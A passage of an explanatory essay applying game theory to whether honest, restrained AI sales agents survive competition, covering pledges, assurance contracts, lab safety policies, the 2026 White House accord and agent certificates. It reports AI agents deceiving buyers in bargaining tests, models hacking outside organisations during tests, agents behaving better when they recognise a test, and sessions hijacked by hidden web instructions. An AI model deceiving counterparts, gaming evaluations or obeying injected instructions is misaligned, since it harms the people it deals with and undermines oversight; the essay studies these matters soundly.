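| 30% | 53% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As conditional cooperators become rarer, a restrained agent meets fewer counterparts who return its cooperation, so fewer principals want one. Adoption shrinks towards zero as x approaches one sixth. At that point everyone is defecting again and both types earn 1, so the share stops falling.

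Without restrained agents, everyone would have defected from the start, but conditional cooperators would have earned as much as selfish principals and remained 40% of the population. Instead, a period of cooperation has reduced their share by more than half. Ao and Wu therefore call restrained AI "self-liquidating".

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) predicts a similar outcome, with competition weeding out constrained agents. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions, since firms set them up differently, build new agents from old ones and copy whatever works. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so Hendrycks expects the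 less constrained agent to do better and spread.

That argument works if counterparts treat the two agents alike, but in Ao and Wu's model, conditional cooperators trust only the agent with fewer options. When x is 0.4, the first principal to adopt a restrained agent earns 1.20, while everyone else earns 1. Restraint later disappears because the trust it creates also raises the earnings of selfish principals.

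Hendrycks's historical evidence is about a different kind of safety. Developers moved from transparent, rule-based programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue to neural networks that perform better but are harder to understand. This shows that competition can lead developers to give up some of a technology's safety features, but it doesn't show that an honest sales agent loses to a dishonest one.

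The bargaining tests in *Used Car Salesbots?* suggest that dishonesty does not always benefit the dishonest side. When untrained sellers' agents knew both sides' price limits and the buyers' agents did not, the sellers misled the buyers but got the smaller share of the gains from trade. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, the uninformed buyers kept about 70%. However, training a small model to maximise the seller's profit raised the price it got from an untrained buyer by 35% to 47% of the total gain from trade, depending on the training method. In one version, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The untrained agents were also fairly dishonest, so none of these results comes from a truly restrained agent.

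### Restraint that is hidden or unreliable

A restrained agent helps its principal only if counterparts notice the restraint. Ao and Wu let each principal see the other's agent with probability ρ. With the same payoffs, adoption now requires x above 1/(6ρ), as long as ρ is more than one third. If principals see each other's agents half the time, the cutoff doubles to one third. When x is 0.4, only a third of conditional cooperators adopt, compared with 70% when agents are always visible. Selection also stops earlier, with conditional cooperators at 33% of the population. Hidden restraint produces less cooperation, so selfish principals have less to exploit.

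An unreliable restraint has the opposite effect. Suppose a restrained agent's limits fail one time in five, and the counterpart can't tell when they do. When they fail, the principal can defect against someone who trusted her agent, or protect herself from someone who was about to cheat it. Counterparts still cooperate with an agent that is usually restrained, so occasional failures make the agent more attractive to her. The cutoff falls from 16.7% to 14.3%, and selection against conditional cooperators continues down to that lower level. With these payoffs, the result holds for failure rates below one third.

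This gives customers a reason to want restrained agents with a small gap in their limits. A builder could attract customers by leaving such a gap, as long as counterparts kept trusting the agent.

### The right to refuse a deal

So far, a restrained agent has had to deal with whoever it meets. Ao and Wu's last variation lets either principal walk away after seeing the other's agent, in which case both get a fixed payoff. Suppose that payoff is 0.5, which is better than being cheated but worse than mutual defection.

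A very different outcome then becomes possible, in which everyone, including selfish principals, adopts a restrained agent and refuses to deal with unrestrained ones. Each principal earns 3. A selfish principal who switched to an unrestrained agent would find no partners and earn 0.5. Since selfish principals and conditional cooperators earn the same, conditional cooperators do not become rarer. This outcome is possible however few of them there are.

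Whether restraint earns more depends on what people expect. Suppose a share z of a selfish principal's counterparts have restrained agents and refuse unrestrained ones, while the rest have unrestrained agents that defect. If he adopts restraint and also refuses unrestrained agents, his average payoff is 3z + 0.5(1 − z). If he doesn't, it is 0.5z + (1 − z). Restraint earns more once z is above one sixth, so he needs to expect only a small share of his counterparts to be restrained. The right to refuse therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game even for people who care only about money.

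But the old outcome is still possible. When x is 0.4 and 70% of conditional cooperators adopt, one in six unrestrained agents belongs to a conditional cooperator, who will cooperate with a restrained agent. A conditional cooperator with a restrained agent therefore gets an average of 1 from dealing with an unrestrained agent, twice what she would get by refusing, so nobody refuses and selfish principals continue to gain.

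Refusal can also hurt the people who use it. When conditional cooperators are between about 8% and 17% of the population, one possible outcome is that they all adopt restrained agents and refuse to deal with everyone else. At 10%, they average 0.75 because they refuse nine deals in ten, while selfish principals keep trading with each other and average 0.95.

Refusal works in this model because principals know which agents to refuse. In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020) studied players who lacked that information when deciding whether to leave. When strangers met at random for a single game, everyone eventually chose to leave, however small the reward for leaving. The option to leave helped cooperation only when players met repeatedly or had reputations. Shen and colleagues took their idea from the economist Justin Yifu Lin, who argued in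 1990 that people in China's communes shirked more once they lost the right to leave, and that this contributed to the famine of 1958 to 1962, though other economists dispute this.

Repeated meetings can supply the missing information with modest losses. *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock, 1994) describes a simulation of 30 players with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player kept a running estimate of the payoff it could expect from every other player, starting at 3, and refused anyone whose estimate fell below 1.6. The estimate dropped to 2.1 after one betrayal and to 1.47 after a second, so a cheat could exploit each trusting partner only twice. The paper reports that players who always cooperate, if they can choose and refuse partners, can survive an invasion by players who always defect.

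According to Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, the option to end a relationship favours cooperation if the payoff from being alone is neither too high nor too low. A factory with only one possible supplier would do badly alone, so it can hardly refuse to deal with that supplier's agent.

### Generous agents and strict ones

An agent that cooperates with everyone may do less to promote cooperation than one that defects against defectors. Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, compared the two in a model where AI agents play alongside humans rather than on their behalf. "Samaritan" agents always cooperate, while "Discriminatory" agents cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The human players copy one another and are more likely to copy someone who earns more than they do.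 Samaritans produced more cooperation when differences in earnings had little influence on whom people copied, and Discriminatory agents produced more when that influence was strong.

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, explains why. Samaritans give defectors more cooperators to imitate, while Discriminatory agents make cooperation more profitable. With the machine-parts payoffs, cheating a Samaritan earns 5 and being honest with it earns 3, so cheating is more profitable however many Samaritans there are. A Discriminatory agent gives an honest player 3 and a cheat 1. Once such agents make up more than half of all players, honesty is more profitable for everyone else. Firms watch their profits closely, so the Discriminatory agent looks better suited to commerce. However, Booker and colleagues assume that it always recognises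 a cheat in advance.

A restrained agent can't copy this strategy, because it isn't allowed to deceive anyone, even a liar. But it can refuse to deal, and in a related model, refusing unfair offers promoted fairness more than making fair ones. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 people who proposed how to divide a sum and 100 who accepted or rejected the proposals. When people had a strong tendency to copy more successful players, AI proposers that always offered half had no effect on their own. About 58 AI receivers that rejected every unfair offer were enough to make both groups of people fair.

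Some evidence suggests that people do not fully reward unconditional cooperation. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas with selfish, cooperative or fair AI agents after exchanging messages. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though they sometimes broke their promises. This is a problem for Ao and Wu's model, in which every conditional cooperator rewards a restrained agent. The response may also depend on culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States in one-off games. Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both.

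### How well the model fits commerce

In Ao and Wu's model, principals are paired at random and never meet again. Real firms choose whom to deal with, and honest ones may deal mostly with each other. Suppose x is 0.4, all conditional cooperators adopt restrained agents, and each principal makes some fraction of her deals with users of the same kind of agent and the rest with principals chosen at random. If that fraction is above about 41%, conditional cooperators make more money than selfish principals, and selection begins to favour them.

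Another assumption of the model is that preferences spread according to the money they bring in. This is plausible for firms, since unprofitable ones close and managers copy successful rivals. It is less plausible for individuals. Few people would lose their scruples because a stranger's agent got a better price for a bicycle, and most people's income doesn't depend on such deals. In the model, all income comes from this one game, so the gap between 1.31 and 2.12 matters more than it would in a household budget. The model predicts the direction of change but not its speed, so even if the mechanism is real, it could take decades to matter.

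Ao and Wu also hold each person's preferences fixed during a deal. But in the die-roll experiments, people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a vague goal, so an unrestrained agent might also make some conditional cooperators behave selfishly.

### A floor under every agent

Ao and Wu's model also includes no law, so what follows about a mandated floor (a minimum standard that binds every principal's agent) is an inference from their payoffs.

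If the floor requires every agent to be restrained and everyone complies, every deal ends in mutual cooperation. Each principal gets a payoff of 3, whatever her preferences, so selfish principals have no advantage and the share of conditional cooperators does not change. Principals no longer need to inspect each other's agents, but the regulator still has to inspect them.

When x is 0.4, even selfish principals gain from the floor, since they average only 2.12 without it. A selfish principal who meets cooperation with probability z averages 5z + (1 − z), which exceeds the 3 he would get under the floor only if z is above one half. He therefore has reason to oppose a floor if most of his counterparts cooperate with him, and to support one otherwise.

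As in any prisoner's dilemma, enforcement has to last. If a tenth of agents evade the floor unnoticed, their principals average 4.6, while a selfish principal who complies averages 2.7, so selection would favour evasion. If the legislature repealed the law while x was still 0.4, selfish principals would go back to unrestrained agents at once, and restraint would start declining again from where it had been.

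## Are public pledges enough?

Without a law that binds everyone, the easiest way for a firm to reassure its counterparts is to promise that its agent will be restrained. Economists call such a promise *cheap talk* if the firm loses nothing by making or breaking it.

### When a promise is worth keeping

If a firm promises restraint and the other firm believes it, the first firm will want to keep its promise in the machine-parts firms' assurance game but will gain by breaking it in their prisoner's dilemma. The other firm can work this out, so in the dilemma it should ignore the promise. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, in *Cheap Talk* (1996), call a promise *self-committing* if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener acts on it. Such a promise doesn't change the payoffs, but it can lead the listener to expect restraint, and in an assurance game the lack of that expectation may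 be the only obstacle to mutual restraint.

Robert Aumann disagreed in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). His example is also an assurance game.

| | Firm B: restrained | Firm B: unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A: restrained** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Firm A: unrestrained** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Firm B learns nothing from Firm A's promise of restraint, because A wants B to believe it whether or not A plans to keep it. If A plans to be restrained, it gets 9 when B is restrained too and 0 when B is not. If A distrusts B and plans to be unrestrained, it still gets more when B is restrained (8) than when B is not (7). Any doubts B had before the promise should therefore remain, and restraint is B's better choice only if it is more than 87.5% sure that A will be restrained.

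The objection is stronger for the machine-parts firms, for whom a successful false promise is worth 4 instead of 1. It doesn't apply to Skyrms's hare hunters, who gain nothing from a companion's trust.

Farrell and Rabin saw the point of Aumann's argument but still expected talk to help. The argument assumes that A decides what to do before it speaks. If A is still undecided and thinks B will believe it, A has a good reason to choose restraint, which would give it 9 rather than 8.

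### Messages in the laboratory

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and colleagues had people play a stag hunt in which the safe choice always earned 800 points. The risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing if only one did. Without messages, experienced players almost never reached the better outcome. When one player in each pair could first announce a choice, 53% of pairs reached it, and when both could, 91% did. One announcement may have worked less well because the sender still had to guess whether the listener believed her.

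Cooper and colleagues' game was an easy test of messages, though, because a player who made the safe choice earned 800 either way and gained nothing by misleading a partner. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Gary Charness tested Aumann's objection with payoffs like those in Aumann's example. Pairs mostly reached the efficient outcome when senders wrote their message before making their choice, but did so much less often when senders chose first. This roughly fits Farrell and Rabin's view, since a promise can influence the speaker's decision only if the promise comes first.

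A firm that configures its sales agent and then advertises it as honest is like the senders who chose first, because it is describing something it has already done, and the description may be false. A pledge about the agents a firm will build next year is closer to the other treatment, because its rivals' responses can still influence the firm.

Clark, Kay and Sefton's *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001) let both players send messages and compared the two kinds of payoffs. Messages moved play towards the efficient outcome in both games, but less so when a player who intended to play safe would still gain from the other's trust. Aumann was therefore partly right. People learn something from promises that are empty in theory, but rely on them less when the speaker has a motive to mislead.

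In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (2002), John Duffy and Nick Feltovich compared words with evidence of past conduct. Before choosing, some players received a message about what their partner intended to do, while others saw what the partner had done in the previous round. Both kinds of information helped, but messages did better in the stag hunt and observed actions did better in the prisoner's dilemma. Past conduct is a better guide to a player than his promises in a dilemma, but a record of cheating can mislead in a stag hunt, because the partner may only have been protecting himself and might gladly cooperate now.

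The value of firms' pledges therefore depends on whether most firms are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, which is disputed. In an assurance game, an industry-wide announcement could move them from mutual lying to mutual honesty. In a prisoner's dilemma, counterparts would do better to ignore the announcement and look at complaints, court records and test purchases.

### Why talk also works in dilemmas

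In experiments, people cooperate more after talking, even when they have no financial reason to cooperate. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that discussion raised cooperation in one-off dilemmas by more than 45 percentage points. A later meta-analysis, Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), also found a large effect, about one standard deviation.

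Some of this fits the assurance-game view. A game whose money payoffs make it a dilemma can be an assurance game for conditional cooperators, who only need to hear that their partner is willing. But a promise may also give people a new reason to cooperate. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied a game in which one player could trust another, who could then repay the trust or keep more money. The share of second players who repaid the trust rose from 44% to 67% when they could send a message first. Their explanation is that a promise raises the other person's expectations, and people feel guilty about letting down someone who is counting on them.

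Christoph Vanberg questioned that explanation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). After players had exchanged messages, Vanberg gave some of them a new partner, who had received a promise from somebody else and didn't know about the switch. The new partner expected just as much, but players were less likely to honour another person's promise than their own. They seemed to care about keeping their word, not only about disappointing their partner.

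Either motive works like the penalties that changed the machine-parts dilemma. If owners feel guilty enough about breaking a promise to an honest counterpart, the dilemma becomes an assurance game. If they felt just as guilty about breaking a promise to a liar, keeping their promise would be better for them whatever the other firm did, but most people probably feel less guilty in that case.

Commerce between AI agents lacks much of what makes promises work in these experiments. Balliet found an effect of 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, and agents mostly deal with each other in writing. If a purchasing agent promises a supplier that it has no other offers and then uses one, the owner who would feel guilty may never read the exchange. A company's pledge can also outlast the executive who made it, and Vanberg's result suggests that a successor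 would feel less bound by it.

### Pledges that wait for others

A firm that distrusts its rivals can make its promise conditional. In an *assurance contract*, each signatory's promise takes effect only once enough others have signed. Several American states have passed laws like this, promising their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote for president once the participating states together hold a majority of all electoral votes.

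Suppose ten firms deal with each other equally often, and each deal has the payoffs of the machine-parts assurance game (T = 5, R = 6, P = 1, S = 0). The table shows one firm's average payoff.

| Restrained firms among the other nine | Payoff with restraint | Payoff without restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.67 |
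| 9 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

A firm does better with restraint only if at least five of the others are restrained. If it keeps an ordinary pledge and only three others do the same, it gets 2.00 instead of the 2.33 it could have had without restraint.

Now suppose the firms can sign a contract that takes effect once six have joined. If fewer than five others sign, the contract doesn't take effect, and a firm gets 1 whether or not it signs. If exactly five others sign, the firm's signature puts the contract into force and raises its payoff from 1 to 3.33. If six others sign, signing raises its payoff from 3.67 to 4. As long as signatories keep their word, signing never leaves a firm worse off, however few others it expects to sign, and once the contract is in force no signatory gains by breaking it.

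With a quota of four, the contract could take effect when each signatory had only three restrained counterparts, so each would gain by breaking it. A quota of ten would allow a single holdout to block the contract.

Alexander Tabarrok suggested a further refinement in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). If the quota is not met, the organiser pays a small bonus to everyone who signed. This gives a firm a reason to sign even if it expects the contract to fail.

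However, Aumann's objection also applies to an unenforced contract. A free rider gains if others restrain their agents, so he has an incentive to sign, help meet the quota and then cheat. If two of the six signatories do this, each of the other four will have only three restrained counterparts and will give up restraint too. A quota of eight would allow for two cheats, but the firms would need to know roughly how many to expect.

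The contract also needs enforcement if the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual restraint is worth only 3 and every signatory gains by cheating. Even if a court would enforce the contract, a quota of six would leave firms waiting for others to sign, because once six others have joined, a firm gets 3.67 by staying out and only 2 by joining. With a quota of ten, no firm gains by staying out, because any refusal leaves all ten with 1. This fits the experiments by Dawes and colleagues, in which contributions rose under a rule against free-riding but not under a money-back guarantee, which protects contributors much as a quota does.

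### The 2023 commitments

Firms that build AI models have made several public pledges. These mostly concern severe risks such as hacking and weapons, and contain little about whether a sales agent may lie to a buyer. The pledges are still evidence of how such firms treat a promise that nobody can enforce.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, protect them from theft, and report publicly on the models' abilities and limits. They also promised to develop ways, such as watermarks, to tell users when AI had made something, according to Akin Gump's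 *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*.

According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulation on much the same issues came into force. The promises did not depend on what rivals did, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already tested their models, and that the testing commitment did not specify what the testing would involve or who would do it.

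Two years later, Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have had security arrangements that it kept private. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how careful the companies were. But rivals deciding whether to trust a company have the same public evidence, so a company that keeps its promise in secret gives nobody else any assurance.

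### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several developers also publish policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities in their models. Anthropic's original policy made an unusually strong promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required protections in place in time (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). A firm that kept such a promise while its rivals continued would get S, the payoff for being restrained alone.

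In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise. The company no longer commits to pausing if it believes it does not lead its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Both the new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and the version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), have an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI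 development*.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. The change shows how little an unenforced promise binds a firm that can rewrite it. But a conditional cooperator would never have wanted to make the original promise without assurance about its rivals, so the new promise may describe Anthropic's intentions more accurately. A free rider could adopt the same wording, though, because it could nearly always point to a careless competitor as an excuse.

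OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

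These clauses resemble assurance contracts but lack two features that make those contracts work: a quota of named rivals whose agreement would make the promise binding, and a judge other than the company itself to decide whether its condition has been met. Two developers that are almost level could each believe they are behind, and a clause like Anthropic's would then require neither to pause. A single careless rival could trigger OpenAI's clause. If several developers had clauses like it, one release could loosen safeguards across the industry, much as the first liar set off the others among Granovetter-style firms with evenly spaced thresholds.

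The clauses also bind only the companies that wrote them. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports. This review can help others judge whether the company is being careful, but reviewers cannot stop it from changing the policy.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that it followed admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that their models had hacked outside organisations during what were supposed to be controlled tests. According to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted it and described it as a start that the whole industry could agree on. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed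 to it, but did not sign.

The text asks each company for four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it gets into computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them separately
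- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed

The promise does not depend on what rivals do. The signatories say they are committed to the controls whether or not the law ever requires them, though they add that it may make sense to turn them into law over time. The accord is stronger in that respect than the companies' own safety policies, but it requires much less, since no company has to pause development or withhold a model because a rival has done so.

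Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) also report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised them before. Signing therefore reveals little about what a company would give up for safety. A developer that wanted everyone restrained and one that hoped to exploit its rivals' caution could both sign willingly, as one would expect from Aumann's argument.

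Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Yet the four layers give no company the right to inspect another's models. The signatories only agree to meet regularly and update their standards. The outside auditor works with the company it audits, and its findings go to a committee of that company's board. The accord sets no penalty, and the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP who would punish a company that failed to comply. But he also thought firms could not simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation were growing.

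In early December, the signatories agreed on dates with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

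These dates make the promises more credible, because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor. A company that misses the deadline while five others meet it will have to explain why. But hiring an auditor costs a large developer very little, and a company could hire one on time and still have weak controls.

Existing law may also give a public pledge some force. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken promise to consumers as deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises to its users, and in 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty on the company for violating the resulting settlement. A specific claim, such as a shop's statement that its sales agent never invents a discount, would be easier to enforce this way than a commitment to "robust" controls. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*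 that Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

Two months after the accord, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a signatory, asked for more than a pledge. He wrote that only law could ensure that every developer complied, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Unless the companies or the government choose to publish the auditors' findings, a rival will know that the audits have begun but not whether any of the six companies has kept its pledge.

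## Can a certificate show that a counterpart's agent is restrained?

A firm that doubts its counterpart's pledge could ask for a certificate, a digitally signed statement about the counterpart's agent. Software can check the certificate in a fraction of a second. Companies have begun to issue such certificates to AI agents, mostly to show whom an agent works for and what it may buy, but it is harder to certify that an agent will not lie.

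### Four claims about an agent

Suppose Firm B's sales agent sends Firm A's purchasing agent a certificate before they bargain. The certificate could contain any of four claims.

| Claim | Example | What Firm A still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | The agent belongs to Firm B | Whether Firm B will honour its offers |
| **Authority** | The agent may sell up to $10,000 of parts for Firm B until Friday | Whether Firm B told it to invent rival buyers |
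| **Configuration** | The agent runs a named model with a particular set of instructions | What it does when a lie would pay |
| **Conduct** | The agent does not deceive counterparts | How anyone found that out |

Firm A needs the claim about conduct, because its best choice in the assurance game depends on how likely B's agent is to be restrained. The other three claims help A estimate this only if it already knows something about Firm B or the model, though they can still help after a lie. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare linking an agent to a person or company with putting a licence plate on a car. A plate helps the police find a driver after a crash, and knowing this may make some drivers more careful, but having a plate doesn't show that a driver is careful.

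Chan and colleagues also discuss certificates for an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use, how freely it can act without a human, and how it handles sensitive information. They advise certifiers to claim only what someone can feasibly know. They warn that it may be difficult to put a useful limit on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule.

The machine-parts firms need much less than that. With a belief threshold of one half, Firm A can sensibly trust an agent that lies in one deal out of a hundred. Even if being exploited were far worse, with S at −9 instead of 0, the threshold would only be 91%. An evaluator could support the claim that an agent lies in fewer than 1% of deals by running 300 test negotiations in which the agent could gain by lying. An agent that lied 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of telling no lies in all 300, so a clean record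 is good evidence that the true rate is lower, as long as the evaluator can recognise a lie.

But this evidence covers only the model, the instructions and the kinds of bargaining in the tests, and an agent may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. Firm A also has to know that the agent it meets is the one the evaluator tested.

### One encounter

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential made of three tokens, which are small signed files. The first identifies the user, as an ordinary website login does. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, which links the other two, limits what the agent may do, and gives an expiry date or an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn it. To give Firm A assurance, an evaluator would have to add a certificate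 about the agent's conduct.

Suppose an evaluator tested Firm B's agent in March, and the agent presents its certificate to Firm A in June. Firm A's software first checks that the certificate is genuine. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to cheat at this step: altering a certificate on its way to the recipient, forging one in the issuer's name, or attaching a genuine one to a different agent. The encryption that already protects most web traffic prevents alteration, and a digital signature exposes a forgery unless someone has stolen the issuer's key.

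Attaching a genuine credential to another agent is harder to prevent, because files are easy to copy. The agent could prove that the credential is its own by signing each message with a matching secret key. That would stop a stranger from using the credential, but Firm B could give the key to an agent that nobody has tested.

The software then checks who issued the certificate. Anyone can set up as an evaluator, and Firm B might own one, so Firm A needs a list of evaluators it trusts. Web browsers keep a similar list of the organisations that may issue certificates to websites.

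If the evaluator is on the list, Firm A's software checks the certificate's expiry date and queries the evaluator's server to see whether the certificate has been revoked. Revocation protects Firm A only if someone has already found and reported a problem, and victims of a successful lie don't know they have anything to report. If the server doesn't respond, Firm A has to either give up the deal or trust a certificate it couldn't fully check.

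The certificate could pass all these checks and still be out of date. Suppose a sales manager at Firm B added a line to the agent's instructions in May, telling it to close every sale, whatever it takes. The model, the owner and the key are the same as in March, so the certificate still looks valid. But a line like this can greatly change how an agent behaves, just as models in the technology race took far more risks when told to act for bold executives.

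The evaluator could guard against this by putting a digital fingerprint of the instructions in the certificate, so that any change would show. But a sales agent's instructions may include prices and stock levels that change every day. The evaluator could fingerprint only a fixed block of rules, but a sentence elsewhere in the instructions might override those rules. Someone also has to confirm that the agent is running the fingerprinted instructions. A company that hosts the agent for Firm B could do that, but if Firm B runs the model on its own computers, Firm A has to trust Firm B.

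An agent's behaviour can also change during a conversation. Chan and colleagues define an *instance* of an AI system as roughly one chat session with one user, and want each instance to have its own ID because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. For example, an outsider might hijack one session with hidden instructions on a web page and leave the others unaffected. Earlier tests of the agent could not have covered what it read during that session.

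Finally, Firm A decides whether to deal. When certificates are new, most honest agents won't have one, so a firm that refused every uncertified agent would lose good business. Chan and colleagues recommend that services still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how much they can do. Firm A could likewise accept an uncertified agent's offer but check its claims by hand. Chan, Wei and colleagues expect that if enough firms preferred certified agents, developers would compete to build agents that qualify.

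### Standards in late 2026

According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to know whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale. Adoption has since grown, but mainly for schemes that deal with identity and authority.

One of the most widely backed standards is Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. Google launched it in April 2025, and more than 150 organisations now support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Each agent publishes an *Agent Card* that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's fields, which include the agent's name, provider, version, skills and login requirements. None of the fields covers how the agent treats its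 counterparts, although developers could add a claim about this through a field for extensions.

Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, A2A has had a standard way to sign a card, which the foundation presents as a way to verify identity. Ghumare (2026) cautions in *A2A v1.0* that readers still have to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key, because a signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it. Without that check, an impostor can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that tasks go to the impostor. A2A has no standard registry of agents. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, signing and verifying cards are both optional, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. The signature also covers only the card, so it remains valid if Firm B's manager rewrites the agent's instructions without changing the card.

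Engineers at Cloudflare and Google are drafting a standard for agents that visit websites at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Under the September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an agent signs its requests and publishes the matching key at a web address, which serves as its name. A website can then tell when the same party returns. According to the draft, a valid signature is no evidence of who runs the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

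This helps an honest firm build a record under one name. It does little against a dishonest firm, because an agent can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this. Someone who intercepts a signed request may also be able to reuse the signature on the same website until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours and lets agents tie a signature to a single page or action.

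Payment companies have gone furthest in certifying agents' authority. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's consent in signed mandates tied to the contents of a transaction, and how Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. Mastercard registers and authenticates agents before any transaction, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Visa Mastercard both launch agentic AI payments tools* (2025). In October 2026, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected to double that number within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026) reports that the two card networks are working with Ant International on a "know your agent" framework that would let their schemes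 work together.

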